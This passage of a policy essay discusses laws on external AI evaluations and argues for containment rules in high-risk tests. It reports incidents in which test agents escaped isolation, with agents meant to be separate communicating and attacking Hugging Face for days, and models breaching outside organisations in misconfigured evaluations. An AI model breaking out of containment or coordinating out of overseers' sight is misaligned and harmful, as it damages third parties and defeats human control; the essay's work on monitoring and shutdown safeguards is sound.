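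Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations are more likely to do the minimum when they assess a system only because the law requires it. Assessors may then struggle to persuade the company to make deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan worries instead that companies will volunteer for tests as a performance to reassure the public, and she thinks strong legal requirements can prevent that.

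Both describe real risks, and which risk matters more depends on what the law requires. If it requires a fixed list of checks, developers will complete the list and stop. If it requires access, time and publication, developers must at least let a capable outsider look for problems, and the outsider decides how hard to look. Developers would find this second kind of law less predictable, because they couldn't know in advance what the evaluator would try. It would also depend heavily on the evaluator's independence, so it should come with the protections for access and funding.

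### Keeping tests contained

Evaluators with deep access will often run a capable model without its safeguards. Several times in 2026, models being tested reached real organisations that had no part in the tests.

The most serious known case began on 11 July, when OpenAI failed to contain agents whose hacking ability it was testing, and they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had been communicating, and that about 700 joined the attack. The attack lasted until 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI discovered that its own agents were probably responsible.

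On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three organisations in misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. Anadolu Agency reported that malicious software from one of the models ran on 15 systems. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident.

A test environment is more likely to be misconfigured when several organisations share the work. One firm may build the practice network, another supply the model and a third run the evaluation, each assuming that someone else has checked that the network is sealed. A law should therefore name one responsible party. The organisation that runs the test is the natural choice, because it can stop the test. The developer should also have to confirm that the environment is secure before handing over a model without safeguards.

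California's new laws on auditors contain no such rules. SB 813 comes closest by making cybersecurity lapses a factor in whether the state suspends a verifier, but that provision doesn't cover developers' own tests, where the known break-ins occurred.

A containment rule could require someone outside the test team to check that each high-risk test is isolated before it starts. It could also require live monitoring by people able to shut the test down, and prompt notice to anyone the model reaches. In the Hugging Face case, a duty to monitor would probably have mattered most, since the attack went on for days. Monitoring a thousand agents at once is difficult, so the rule might also have to limit how many can run together until developers show they can supervise more.

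Stricter containment makes some tests less realistic. A model cut off from the internet can't use the online tools a real attacker would have, so it may look less capable than it is. Testers can copy many of those tools onto a closed network, at some expense. For the few tests that need a live connection, the law could require the regulator's approval and written consent from the owner of every system the model is allowed to access.
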